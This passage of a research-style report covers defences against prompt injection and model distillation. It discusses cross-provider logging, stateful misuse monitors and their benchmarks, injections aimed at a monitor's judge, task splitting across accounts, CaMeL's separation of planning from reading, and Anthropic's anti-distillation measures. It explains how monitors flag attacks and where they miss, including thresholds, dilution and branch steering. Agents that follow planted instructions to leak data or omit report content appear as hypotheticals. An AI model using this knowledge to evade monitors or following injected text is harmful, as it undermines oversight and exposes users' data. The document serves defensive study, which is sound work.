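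Connected services can pass text on to other services. The security firm PromptArmor (not the detector of the same name) tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. According to The Next Web, 931 of them, or 37%, changed within six weeks, and their vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. About two in five of the Claude connectors called other AI services. A search of meetings through Zoom's connector could go to any of ten outside AI services. Calling another service isn't a flaw in itself, but a label showing where a text came from would have to survive every transfer. A company's list of where its data go can also soon be out of date.

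### The records that would show the whole chain

To reconstruct an injection, an investigator has to follow the text from its arrival to its effect. The table shows the records needed to do this when the assistant's maker also runs the mail and file services, as with Copilot, and when another company runs the mail service, as with ChatGPT connected to a Gmail account.

| Stage | Record needed | Copilot with Microsoft's own services | ChatGPT connected to Gmail |
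|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Sender, time and message identifier | Microsoft | Google |
| Reading | Which passages went into which request, and for which user | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Storage | Which text led to each memory entry | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Sending | Destination and content of each outgoing request | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Use of the stolen data | Activity on the attacker's server | The attacker | The attacker |

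Reddy and Gujral recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing data while protecting users' privacy. These logs are useful together only if they share identifiers. The assistant's record of what it read has to include the mail service's message identifier, and the record of any memory entry or outgoing request that followed has to include the assistant's request identifier.

Without shared identifiers, the investigator has to match events by time. If the repairs manager receives 100 emails a day and a stored note causes harm six weeks after it was written, about 4,200 emails could be the source. Logging hashes, as OWASP suggests, helps when a passage reaches the model unchanged, because identical texts have identical hashes. If the assistant has rewritten the passage as a note, the hashes differ and can't be used to link the note to its source.

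A single owner can join the records more easily, but may not do so. Microsoft ran every service in the Copilot column, yet outside researchers discovered EchoLeak, and bringing the right teams together still took time. Mail, file storage and an assistant may belong to different departments that each measure whether their own product works correctly, as the mail service did in EchoLeak.

Separate companies have more reasons not to join their records. The logs contain private correspondence, so contracts or privacy laws may limit what a mail provider can share with an AI company. The companies may also delete their logs after different periods, so if a planted note stays unused for weeks, some of the records may be gone by the time it takes effect. Companies usually need a reason to investigate, and neither may see one, because the mail provider delivered an ordinary-looking message and the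 AI company answered a paying customer's request.

The organisation that loses the data may hold the least evidence of the attack. In ShadowLeak, the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, where, according to Infosecurity Magazine, neither the user's computer nor the employer's network defences could detect the transfer. An employer monitoring its own network might record only that somebody had used ChatGPT. To find out more, it would have to ask OpenAI what the assistant read and sent, and ask Google which outsider wrote the email. Both companies would have to pay to keep and search those records, while the employer would get most of the benefit.

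## What can be seen by linking sessions, accounts and providers?

Requests in a single conversation are the easiest records to link, because one company already holds them all. Linking several accounts takes more computing and means using one customer's text to judge another's. Linking records across companies also raises legal questions. A stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests to judge new ones, can work at any of these levels.

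### Queries within one session

Someone trying to extract a system prompt may ask many versions of the same question. Nayan and colleagues built a monitor called AdvGuard to detect this. It begins with their prompt classifier, which blocks obvious attempts. Queries that pass go into a similarity graph, which links queries with similar meanings.

When a query arrives, the software turns it into an embedding, the kind of number list that the MMD detector uses, and finds the most similar earlier query in the session. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software links the two queries, with the similarity as the link's weight. The team set the threshold so that only about a fifth of 10,000 harmless queries had a match above it. Unrelated questions mostly stay separate, while reworded versions of one question form a growing group. The group's score is the sum of its links' weights.

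AdvGuard then applies Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers that measures how many standard deviations the highest score is above the average. A high score doesn't prove an attack, because a customer who asks for 30 revisions of a letter also produces a large group of similar queries. AdvGuard therefore uses a small neural network to examine the pattern of links in any group the test flags.

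Suppose a group has five queries and four links, each with a weight of 0.8, so its score is 3.2. The links could form a chain, in which each query resembles the one before, or a star, in which four queries resemble the fifth. To distinguish them, the software turns each link into a point and connects two points if their links share a query. The chain then has three connections and the star has six. The network learns from labelled examples which patterns are typical of extraction, although neither shape is suspicious in itself.

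Nayan's team mixed one attack query with every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the collection, and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. When the harmless queries came from longer conversations, the prompt classifier alone caught 69% of attacks, and adding the graph and the outlier test raised this to 100%. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, those stages flagged 6.7% of harmless queries, which the neural network reduced to 3.2%. The paper's results are not entirely consistent, because the full system's false positive rate is zero on two of the conversation collections in the comparison of stages but at least 1.3% on all three in the main test.

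The team also tested AdvGuard against two attack programs that adjusted their queries after each reply. The programs recovered 73–95% of system prompts word for word without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper, an existing defence that checks the model's replies, did equally well on this measure but also needs access to the prompt. AdvGuard reads only the queries and takes about 33 milliseconds for each.

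The graph matters less against a quick attack. AdvGuard applies the outlier test only once a group has 30 queries, but a single reply can contain a whole system prompt, so the prompt classifier has to stop such an attack alone. The test traffic contained far more attacks than most services receive, and at realistic rates most alarms would be false. When the neural network flags a group, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session, so an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses more than one answer. The design doesn't cover instructions hidden in documents or people working together from separate accounts.

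### Accounts within one provider

In November 2025 Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty targets, in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic identified the campaign afterwards by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to connect such evidence while an attack is still under way.

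Their monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using only the conversation it belongs to. It then turns the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from any account. If no centre is close enough, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the nearest cluster, and the monitor adjusts that cluster's centre.

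Clustering keeps the monitor fast. If a million past conversations form 5,000 clusters, the monitor compares a new request with 5,000 clusters instead of a million conversations. It also keeps a list of the most suspicious conversations in each cluster, without duplicates.

The monitor calls a language model to act as judge only when a request looks suspicious, though not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or when the highest scores in a cluster add up to enough evidence. Suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9 and calls the judge when a cluster's four highest scores total more than 1.8. Four conversations from four accounts, each scoring 0.5, would all pass. But because their scores total 2.0, the monitor would send the next related request to the judge, which reads it alongside the earlier conversations and allows or refuses it.

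The method relies on the parts of an attack having something in common because they serve the same goal. A distillation campaign that sends variations of one prompt from hundreds of accounts might also form a cluster, although Brown's team tested only cyberattacks. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude probably wouldn't form one, because real people wrote them for unrelated purposes.

To simulate a provider's traffic, the team hid attacks on security exercises among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. The harmless conversations outnumbered the attackers' by 10 or 100 to one. One mix, for example, had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The team used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new background traffic. The standard monitor in the table used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

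| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations for every attacker conversation, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused at least one request in 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to disrupt 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks. The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. On a measure of the slowest detections, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal under the stateful monitor and 37.2 under the standard one. This measure counts missed attacks at their full length, so it reflects both how early a monitor catches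 attacks and how many it catches.

About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because only a small share went to the judge.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as background traffic grows very large. Both monitors caught fewer attacks in the larger background, but the table doesn't show the narrowing clearly because the monitors ran at different false positive rates in the two settings. Even in the larger background, attackers produced about 1% of the conversations, probably a far larger share than at a large provider.

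The definition of success is also generous. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker then carries on. A false positive rate of 1.47% would mean interrupting about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in the example. These results support using the monitor to choose cases for closer review, but they don't justify suspending everyone it flags.

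Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions, with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of an attack when they changed accounts. The team also found that ambiguous conversations caused false alarms by staying in a cluster's memory too long and making later ones look suspicious, so it changed how the monitor removes duplicates and ranks evidence.

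Some participants tried to inject instructions into the judge itself, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). The judge is vulnerable to injection, as any judge is, and it reads text from several accounts at once.

### What monitors are now measured on

A benchmark of obviously forbidden questions can't show whether a monitor detects work split into harmless-looking parts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, proposed measuring how much an attacker gains and how easily a defender can detect the attempt. They call the gain uplift:

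uplift = success rate with the protected model's help − success rate of a weak, unprotected model alone

Uplift is close to zero if the weak model can already do the task, so the researchers needed questions too hard for weak models that well-protected models refused. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity.

They also tested a monitor that follows one user across sessions. It scores every prompt, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious and gives them to a language model to judge together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. A smaller, specially trained model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the judge connects the prompts. False positives rose sharply when harmful prompts were a small part of a user's history.

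More recent work also measures when a monitor flags misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contain a harmful task that the user has split into parts, and others contain a prompt injection in a tool result. In each harmful transcript they marked a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. An earlier flag interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a later one can't recover data already sent.

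The table compares three ways of using the same model as a monitor. The last two columns show results when up to 10% of harmless transcripts may trigger false alarms.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injections | First flag in the window, split tasks | First flag in the window, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall intention behind the conversation so far | 0.960 | 0.521 | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
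| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43% | 95% |
| Passages that another model call has picked out as relevant | 0.953 | 0.990 | 50% | 90% |

All three had an AUC of at least 0.95 on split tasks, but at best half of their first flags came at the right time. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work.

The AUC of 0.521 on injections is partly a result of how the benchmark defines harm. The harmless transcripts contain the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent refuses to follow them. A monitor that looks for malicious text will flag both kinds of transcript. This counts as a failure if the monitor is meant to stop the agent, but a security team would probably still want to know that someone had planted the text.

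With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of split-task transcripts even when the agent had refused at the point where harm would have begun. The exact percentages may not carry over to real agents, because a single model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools, and language models marked where harm began in the split tasks.

Each of those transcripts covers one conversation. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests attacks that become visible only across sessions. Its benchmark reports false alarms separately for ordinary harmless traffic and for harmless traffic chosen to resemble an attack, and measures how much computation a monitor can reuse from one check to the next.

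A language-model monitor given the full history caught roughly half as many attacks when the evidence appeared only across sessions, even though the history fitted within the model's input limit. A monitor that kept the 50 most informative pieces of text did better in both tests. The evidence is preliminary because each test had only 54 scenarios and the judges all came from one family of models. Azarafrooz works for a security company and designed both the benchmark and the monitor that did best on it.

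Azarafrooz argues that monitors should examine incoming requests instead of waiting for logs of what happened. The argument uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If an attacker's goal affects the request, the request affects the agent's actions, and the actions affect the logs, then:

information about the goal in the request ≥ information in the actions ≥ information in the logs

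Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any. Judging the agent's actions can still work much better for injections, as it did in Pramod's results, because the inequality concerns how much information is available, and a real monitor may not be able to use all of it. The inequality also assumes that the goal reaches the agent only through the request. In an indirect injection, the goal arrives in a retrieved document, so a monitor also has to examine that document or what the agent does after reading it.

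### What providers can tell each other

A monitor cannot combine evidence from accounts it cannot connect. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this limit formally. Sometimes another company has the information needed to connect them. For example, one provider may have banned a group of accounts that shared a payment card, while another has just accepted ten new customers with that card and has no reason to suspect them.

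The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, is the main body through which AI developers exchange such information. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to access or manipulate models without permission, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

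In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute judged, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, that details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum gave some details the following February in its *Progress Update*, which reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also announced a trial of sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models.

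The 2025 agreement less clearly covers distillation, since a customer who buys ordinary answers may not be getting unauthorised access in the usual sense. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called this a strong first step but said further sharing would need more explicit government oversight.

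SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic also shares technical indicators of distillation outside the Forum, with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Such indicators can include network addresses or patterns of account creation, which other companies can search for in their own records.

Each type of company holds a different part of the evidence:

| Company | Evidence it may hold | Why it may not share it |
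|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, embeddings, account and payment details | Competition law, users' privacy and the secrecy of its detection methods |
| Cloud platform that sells access to others' models | The business customer's identity, billing and total use | Promises of confidentiality to its customers |
| Reseller | Which person or company sent each request | Loss of business, or its own part in the scheme |
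| Operator of a product built on the model | The user, the retrieved documents and the tool calls | Contracts with users and the privacy of their records |

A reseller could often tell whether 500 accounts belong to 500 people or one company, but it has the least reason to help. Even an honest reseller may be unable to detect some copying. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's conversations is harder to stop than direct attacks. If a company collects conversations from willing users and sells them as training data, the original requests were genuine, so the provider has no false account to find. The evidence of copying is in the sale, which the provider doesn't know about.

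A provider facing a campaign that sends millions of requests a day needs a warning from its competitors while the campaign is still running. An incident report may help investigators, but it usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after the event. In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that confusing them leads to badly designed systems.

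### What the law leaves unclear

Competition law restricts agreements between competitors. Exchanging a list of network addresses used in an attack seems unlikely to harm competition. Agreeing on which customers to refuse is riskier, because it could also shut out a rival or a reseller that offers lower prices. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and keep members within competition law, but it has not said publicly what it allows members to share or agree on.

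Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June that companies need clearer guidance on what they may share under competition and export-control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked when the government might have to disclose sensitive information that companies had volunteered. A company may hesitate to describe its detection methods to an agency if the description could later become public.

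Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law. A complaint isn't proof, and this one concerns the speed of development rather than the exchange of threat data, but it could make the companies' lawyers more cautious about any cooperation between them.

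Privacy laws and contracts restrict what providers can tell each other, as they restrict the sharing of logs after an injection. European data-protection law, for example, requires a company to have a specific purpose for using personal data and to keep no more than it needs for that purpose. Providers can reduce the problem by exchanging indicators instead of conversations, but some indicators are also personal data.

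Two providers could compare hashes of their customers' phone numbers without exchanging the numbers themselves, but the numbers can be recovered from the hashes. There are only about a billion possible UK mobile numbers, so an ordinary computer could hash them all and look up the matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but any provider that holds the key still could.

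### What monitoring costs honest users

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". How intrusive it is depends on how much data it keeps and who reads that data. Comparing queries within a session uses text that the service already has to process. Comparing accounts is more intrusive, because one customer's conversation may be used as evidence in a decision about a stranger.

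Stateful monitoring can work with only part of the history. AdvGuard holds only the 20 highest-risk groups of queries and can clear its graph every 24 hours. The monitor for individual users in Brown and colleagues' 2025 work keeps up to 30 prompts, and Azarafrooz's monitor keeps 50 pieces of text. In Azarafrooz's small test, the monitor with limited memory was more accurate than the one that read the full history.

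A provider that deletes text quickly can't search it later for a newly discovered kind of campaign. The records a monitor keeps may also be unusually sensitive, since the prompts that look most suspicious could include a nurse's questions about poisons. Embeddings are safer to store than the original text but aren't anonymous, because they can reveal what a person was writing about.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues refuses a request, AdvGuard blocks the rest of a session, and the 2025 monitor denies a flagged user any further requests. A user whose request is refused can often rephrase it. Suspending the account of a small business whose product runs on the API could stop all its sales, so a suspension should require much stronger evidence than a refusal.

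Evidence from other accounts also makes appeals difficult. Suppose a student's network-security homework resembles several tasks in a real attack, and the monitor puts them in the same cluster. To explain a suspension, the provider would have to describe other people's conversations and might reveal how the monitor works. A human reviewer could read the evidence on the student's behalf, but would then be reading several customers' private text.

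Stronger identity checks would let providers link accounts more reliably, but Sun and colleagues point out that these checks reduce access and privacy. A company with registered offices can prove its identity more easily than a student, a refugee or a researcher who needs to work anonymously. The checks would most affect people who buy access through resellers because they can't open an account directly.

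The case for monitoring within a session or account is therefore fairly strong, provided that the service keeps little text and starts with mild measures. Linking accounts can be worth the intrusion when the monitor passes few conversations to a judge and a person reviews any suspension. Sharing names between providers is harder to justify, because one company's mistake could cut a customer off from several providers at once. Sharing an attack pattern that each provider checks against its own records carries less of this risk. The Frontier Model Forum's update lists the kinds of information its members exchanged, but not how many attacks this helped stop or how many honest customers it affected.

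## Which protections work without recognising the attack?

A defender can limit what an attack achieves even if nobody notices it. To limit prompt injection, the defender can restrict what a model that follows injected instructions is able to do. Extraction can be limited by restricting what each answer reveals and how many answers a customer can collect.

### Fewer permissions and human approval

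Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The repairs manager's assistant could leak tenants' phone numbers because it could read every tenant's record. It needs only one flat's record to book a job, so the housing association could set the records system to release only that one. The model might still follow an injected instruction, but this would expose one tenant's record instead of hundreds.

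Giving the agent a more specific request also helps protect it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, groups tasks by how much the user leaves to the agent. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the request specified everything. If the user asks the agent to deal with a letter, following the letter's instructions is part of the task. The agent has little reason to follow such instructions if the user has only asked it to pay a named firm £240. The groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the same pattern generally appeared when the agents had prompt-based or filter-based defences.

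When a permission is necessary but dangerous, the software can pause and ask a person for approval. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring approval for actions including money transfers, deletions, publication outside the organisation, bulk exports and changes to live systems. The approval screen should show the recipient and content taken directly from the tool call, because planted text can influence a description the model writes.

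People also stop reading approval screens that are nearly always harmless. Suppose the repairs manager approves 40 actions a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. She would see an attack about once every 250 working days. Approval therefore works best when it is reserved for a few actions with serious consequences. Even then, she can only judge from what she knows. If a contractor's new bank details look plausible, she has to phone the contractor to check them.

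### Credentials outside the model's context

An agent often needs a password or API key to use another service. If a user pastes the key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory and any code it writes. An attacker who extracts one copy can use the key from their own computer, as in the AgentCore attack that Zenity disclosed.

Kenney's team describe a design in which the key never enters the model's context. The model names a connector, such as "GitHub", and software outside the agent's environment adds the key to the outgoing request only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector. If an injection redirects the request elsewhere, it is sent without the key.

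Researchers at Corvic AI tested their company's own product of this kind in September 2026. All 16 checks they ran gave the results specified in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the connector worked. The key did not appear in the agent's environment settings, in the files they searched or in the request as the agent's code prepared it. It also did not reach three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive.

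Another connector failed because the software put its key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked. The test was small and did not cover redirected requests or a compromised destination, so it is better evidence that the design can work than that it always will.

The team also rated eight threats before and after adding the protection, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but indirect injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense because an agent that can't see a key can still use it through the connector. If the key permits deletion, a deceived agent can delete things.

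### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Permissions apply to a whole task, but an injection can misuse a permission the task needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email. A deceived agent can put confidential data in a plausible message, and restricting which services the agent can contact won't prevent this. The defender needs to check what data goes into each call and where that data came from.

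In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this division with labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how it works with a small task. A user wants an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at three. The privileged model sees this request but not the chat, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

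| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the chat messages | Messages: from outside, untrusted |
| 2 | The quarantined model finds Bob's address in them | Address: from the quarantined model, untrusted |
| 3 | The interpreter prepares to send "Meeting at 3pm" to the address | Text: from the plan, trusted. Recipient: untrusted |

If somebody plants an instruction in the chat telling the assistant to send them a private file, the privileged model never reads it, and the plan contains no step that opens a file. The quarantined model does read the instruction and may be misled, but the worst it can do is return a wrong address.

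The labels deal with the wrong address. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the call and its labels and either allows or refuses it. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies is:

always (the agent sends a direct message ⇒ the recipient is trusted)

The address came from the chat, so under this policy the interpreter refuses to send the message. It doesn't need to find the planted instruction or work out whether the address is false. It would also refuse Bob's real address, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The operator could have the software ask the user to confirm the address, or look Bob up in a staff directory that the operator has marked as trusted.

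The second part of the label protects private information by listing who may read it. Suppose the message to Bob included a tenant's phone number that only staff may read. If Bob were an outside contractor, a policy could refuse the message even though his address came from the trusted directory. The system attacked in EchoLeak lacked this kind of check.

Labels also have to carry over when software combines data. CaMeLoT gives any result the least trusted label among its inputs. If an assistant merges one outside email and four internal ones into a paragraph, the whole paragraph counts as untrusted. This is cautious, since most of the paragraph may be harmless, but it keeps the outside email's label from being lost.

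CaMeL checks each call as the program reaches it, so a long task may fail near the end. Nikolaou's team therefore built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every order the steps could run in, and a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a company may require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. If a plan leaves out the approval, CaMeLoT returns the faulty path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

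### Security and lost usefulness

The usual test for these designs is *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on this test than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The simpler defences were marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, and limiting the agent in advance to the tools the task seemed to need.

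The AgentDojo paper describes its original attacks as relatively simple. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a detector, but it matters less in a test of CaMeL's fixed plan, because a cleverly worded injection has no more access to the privileged model than a clumsy one. The protection depends instead on the interpreter, the labels and the policies being right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python makes this harder to guarantee, because features such as its flexible data types make it difficult to analyse where information flows.

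A filter can be at least as disruptive as a redesigned agent. In *AutoDojo*, adding the detector PIGuard to an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but the benchmark's own attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters and prompt-based defences, partly because the model has to write a program where an ordinary agent would choose its next tool. CaMeL also makes agents less useful, though *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects this loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Operators also have to write the policies, and a policy that is too strict will keep interrupting honest work. But CaMeL needs no access to a model's internals, so operators can use it with models they reach through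 an API.

### What a fixed plan can't protect

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If the repairs manager asks her assistant to do everything on a contractor's checklist, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the untrusted checklist. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) treats such tasks as a basic limitation of the design. A related system, Fides, plans one action at a time and hides the tools' output from the planner. This is more flexible, but the planner still can't follow instructions in text hidden from it.

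False data can also send a correct plan down the wrong branch. Suppose the manager's assistant has a plan to accept any quote under £500 and ask her about the rest. A contractor who falsely describes a £900 job as costing £450 gets it accepted without adding a step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this "branch steering" and studies it in agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an attacker can change what the agent sees. A policy could require approval whenever untrusted data decides a branch, but many everyday tasks have such branches, so the manager would get far more approval requests.

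The separation between planning and reading can also fail when one agent passes text to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a database agent that passes planted text to an email agent. If the email agent's planner treats the message as a request from its user, it reads the attacker's instruction directly. Even if each agent separates planning from reading correctly, the text must keep its untrusted label when it passes between them.

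Even perfect labels would not stop the contractor from getting the delays left out of a building report. The planted sentence causes the quarantined model to omit the paragraph about the delays, and the interpreter then shows the summary to the tenant as planned. The operator can reduce the risk by linking each part of the summary to the original passage, but these links won't reveal that a paragraph is missing.

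### Limiting what answers reveal

Against extraction, the provider can make each answer less informative. After Carlini's team recovered a layer of weights, OpenAI and Google restricted the features that had exposed it. Withholding log probabilities also hides the model's exact preferences among possible answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. With log probabilities, a caller learns this from one query. Without them, the caller has to repeat the question and count the answers. The standard error of that estimate after *n* answers is:

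√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

The caller needs 2,400 answers to bring it down to one percentage point. But restricting log probabilities hardly affects a competitor who wants to imitate the model's writing or programming, because they can train on the answers themselves. The restriction also hurts honest developers, who use the probabilities to tell when a model is unsure.

Withholding a model's full reasoning protects more of what a distiller wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, says that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. This helps even when the provider never sees the copier, because transcripts bought from others also contain only the summary. SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accuses, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from Claude's users.

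### Identity checks and limits on use

A copier can get round a rate limit by opening more accounts, and identity checks make that harder. Anthropic requires them when it detects signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble. But when Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The company now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

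A spending limit is more useful than an identity check when the attacker uses a key stolen from a genuine customer, since the customer would pass the check. Anthropic says resellers use such keys. If a small firm normally spends £50 a month and caps its account at £100, a thief can take at most £100 worth of answers before the key stops working. The firm's own software stops too, so the cap has to leave room for a busy month. Providers can also start new accounts on low limits and raise them as the customer builds a history, although this slows down honest start-ups.

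### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes the results of several changes made over the previous months. One of them, preserved thinking, concerns how developers return Claude's reasoning to the API. The API gives developers the reasoning in encrypted blocks they can't read. Their software sends the blocks back with each new message so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

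According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Anthropic says editing this earlier context is a common technique in distillation campaigns.

| Measure | What it does | Possible cost to honest developers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved thinking | Rejects requests that alter the context before an earlier block of reasoning | Software that shortens conversations or changes tools partway through may need rewriting |
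| Blocks tied to accounts | Lets only the account that created a block, or a linked one, use it | Slower responses and more tokens after switching accounts |
| Two-stage classifiers | Block requests that try to obtain protected reasoning | Some legitimate requests blocked, sometimes with a charge |
| Account limits and bans | Restrict or close accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction | Loss of service for anyone wrongly suspected |

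Anthropic introduced preserved thinking in stages. For Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only API accounts created since 31 August, because the company saw the most abuse among new accounts. For the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account.

Developers can avoid the error by having the API drop the affected blocks. The model then answers without its earlier reasoning, which can make it produce far more tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. It also offers a tool for summarising long conversations, to replace the developers' own versions that the check is most likely to disrupt. Leaving the context unchanged saves customers money, because the API can reuse earlier computation and charge less for it.

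Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same claim, since a tenfold fall leaves 10% and a hundredfold fall leaves 1%.

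Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic calculated this result from its own estimates of how much reasoning distillers had extracted on its platform. Those estimates can include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. If some distillers found a way to avoid notice, the estimates would fall just as they would if those distillers had given up. Anthropic has the best data on the question, and it has disclosed large campaigns against its own models, but outsiders can't check how complete its estimates are.

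A large percentage reduction can also leave a copier with plenty of data. If the reduction applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. Even the lower figure is well above the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. Closing accounts quickly has a similar limit. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, two hours would still yield about 250,000.

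The measures may still make distillation much less attractive, because a campaign that keeps losing its accounts costs more and produces less. But part of the benefit to Anthropic may come from distillers going elsewhere. Anthropic's September report says that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

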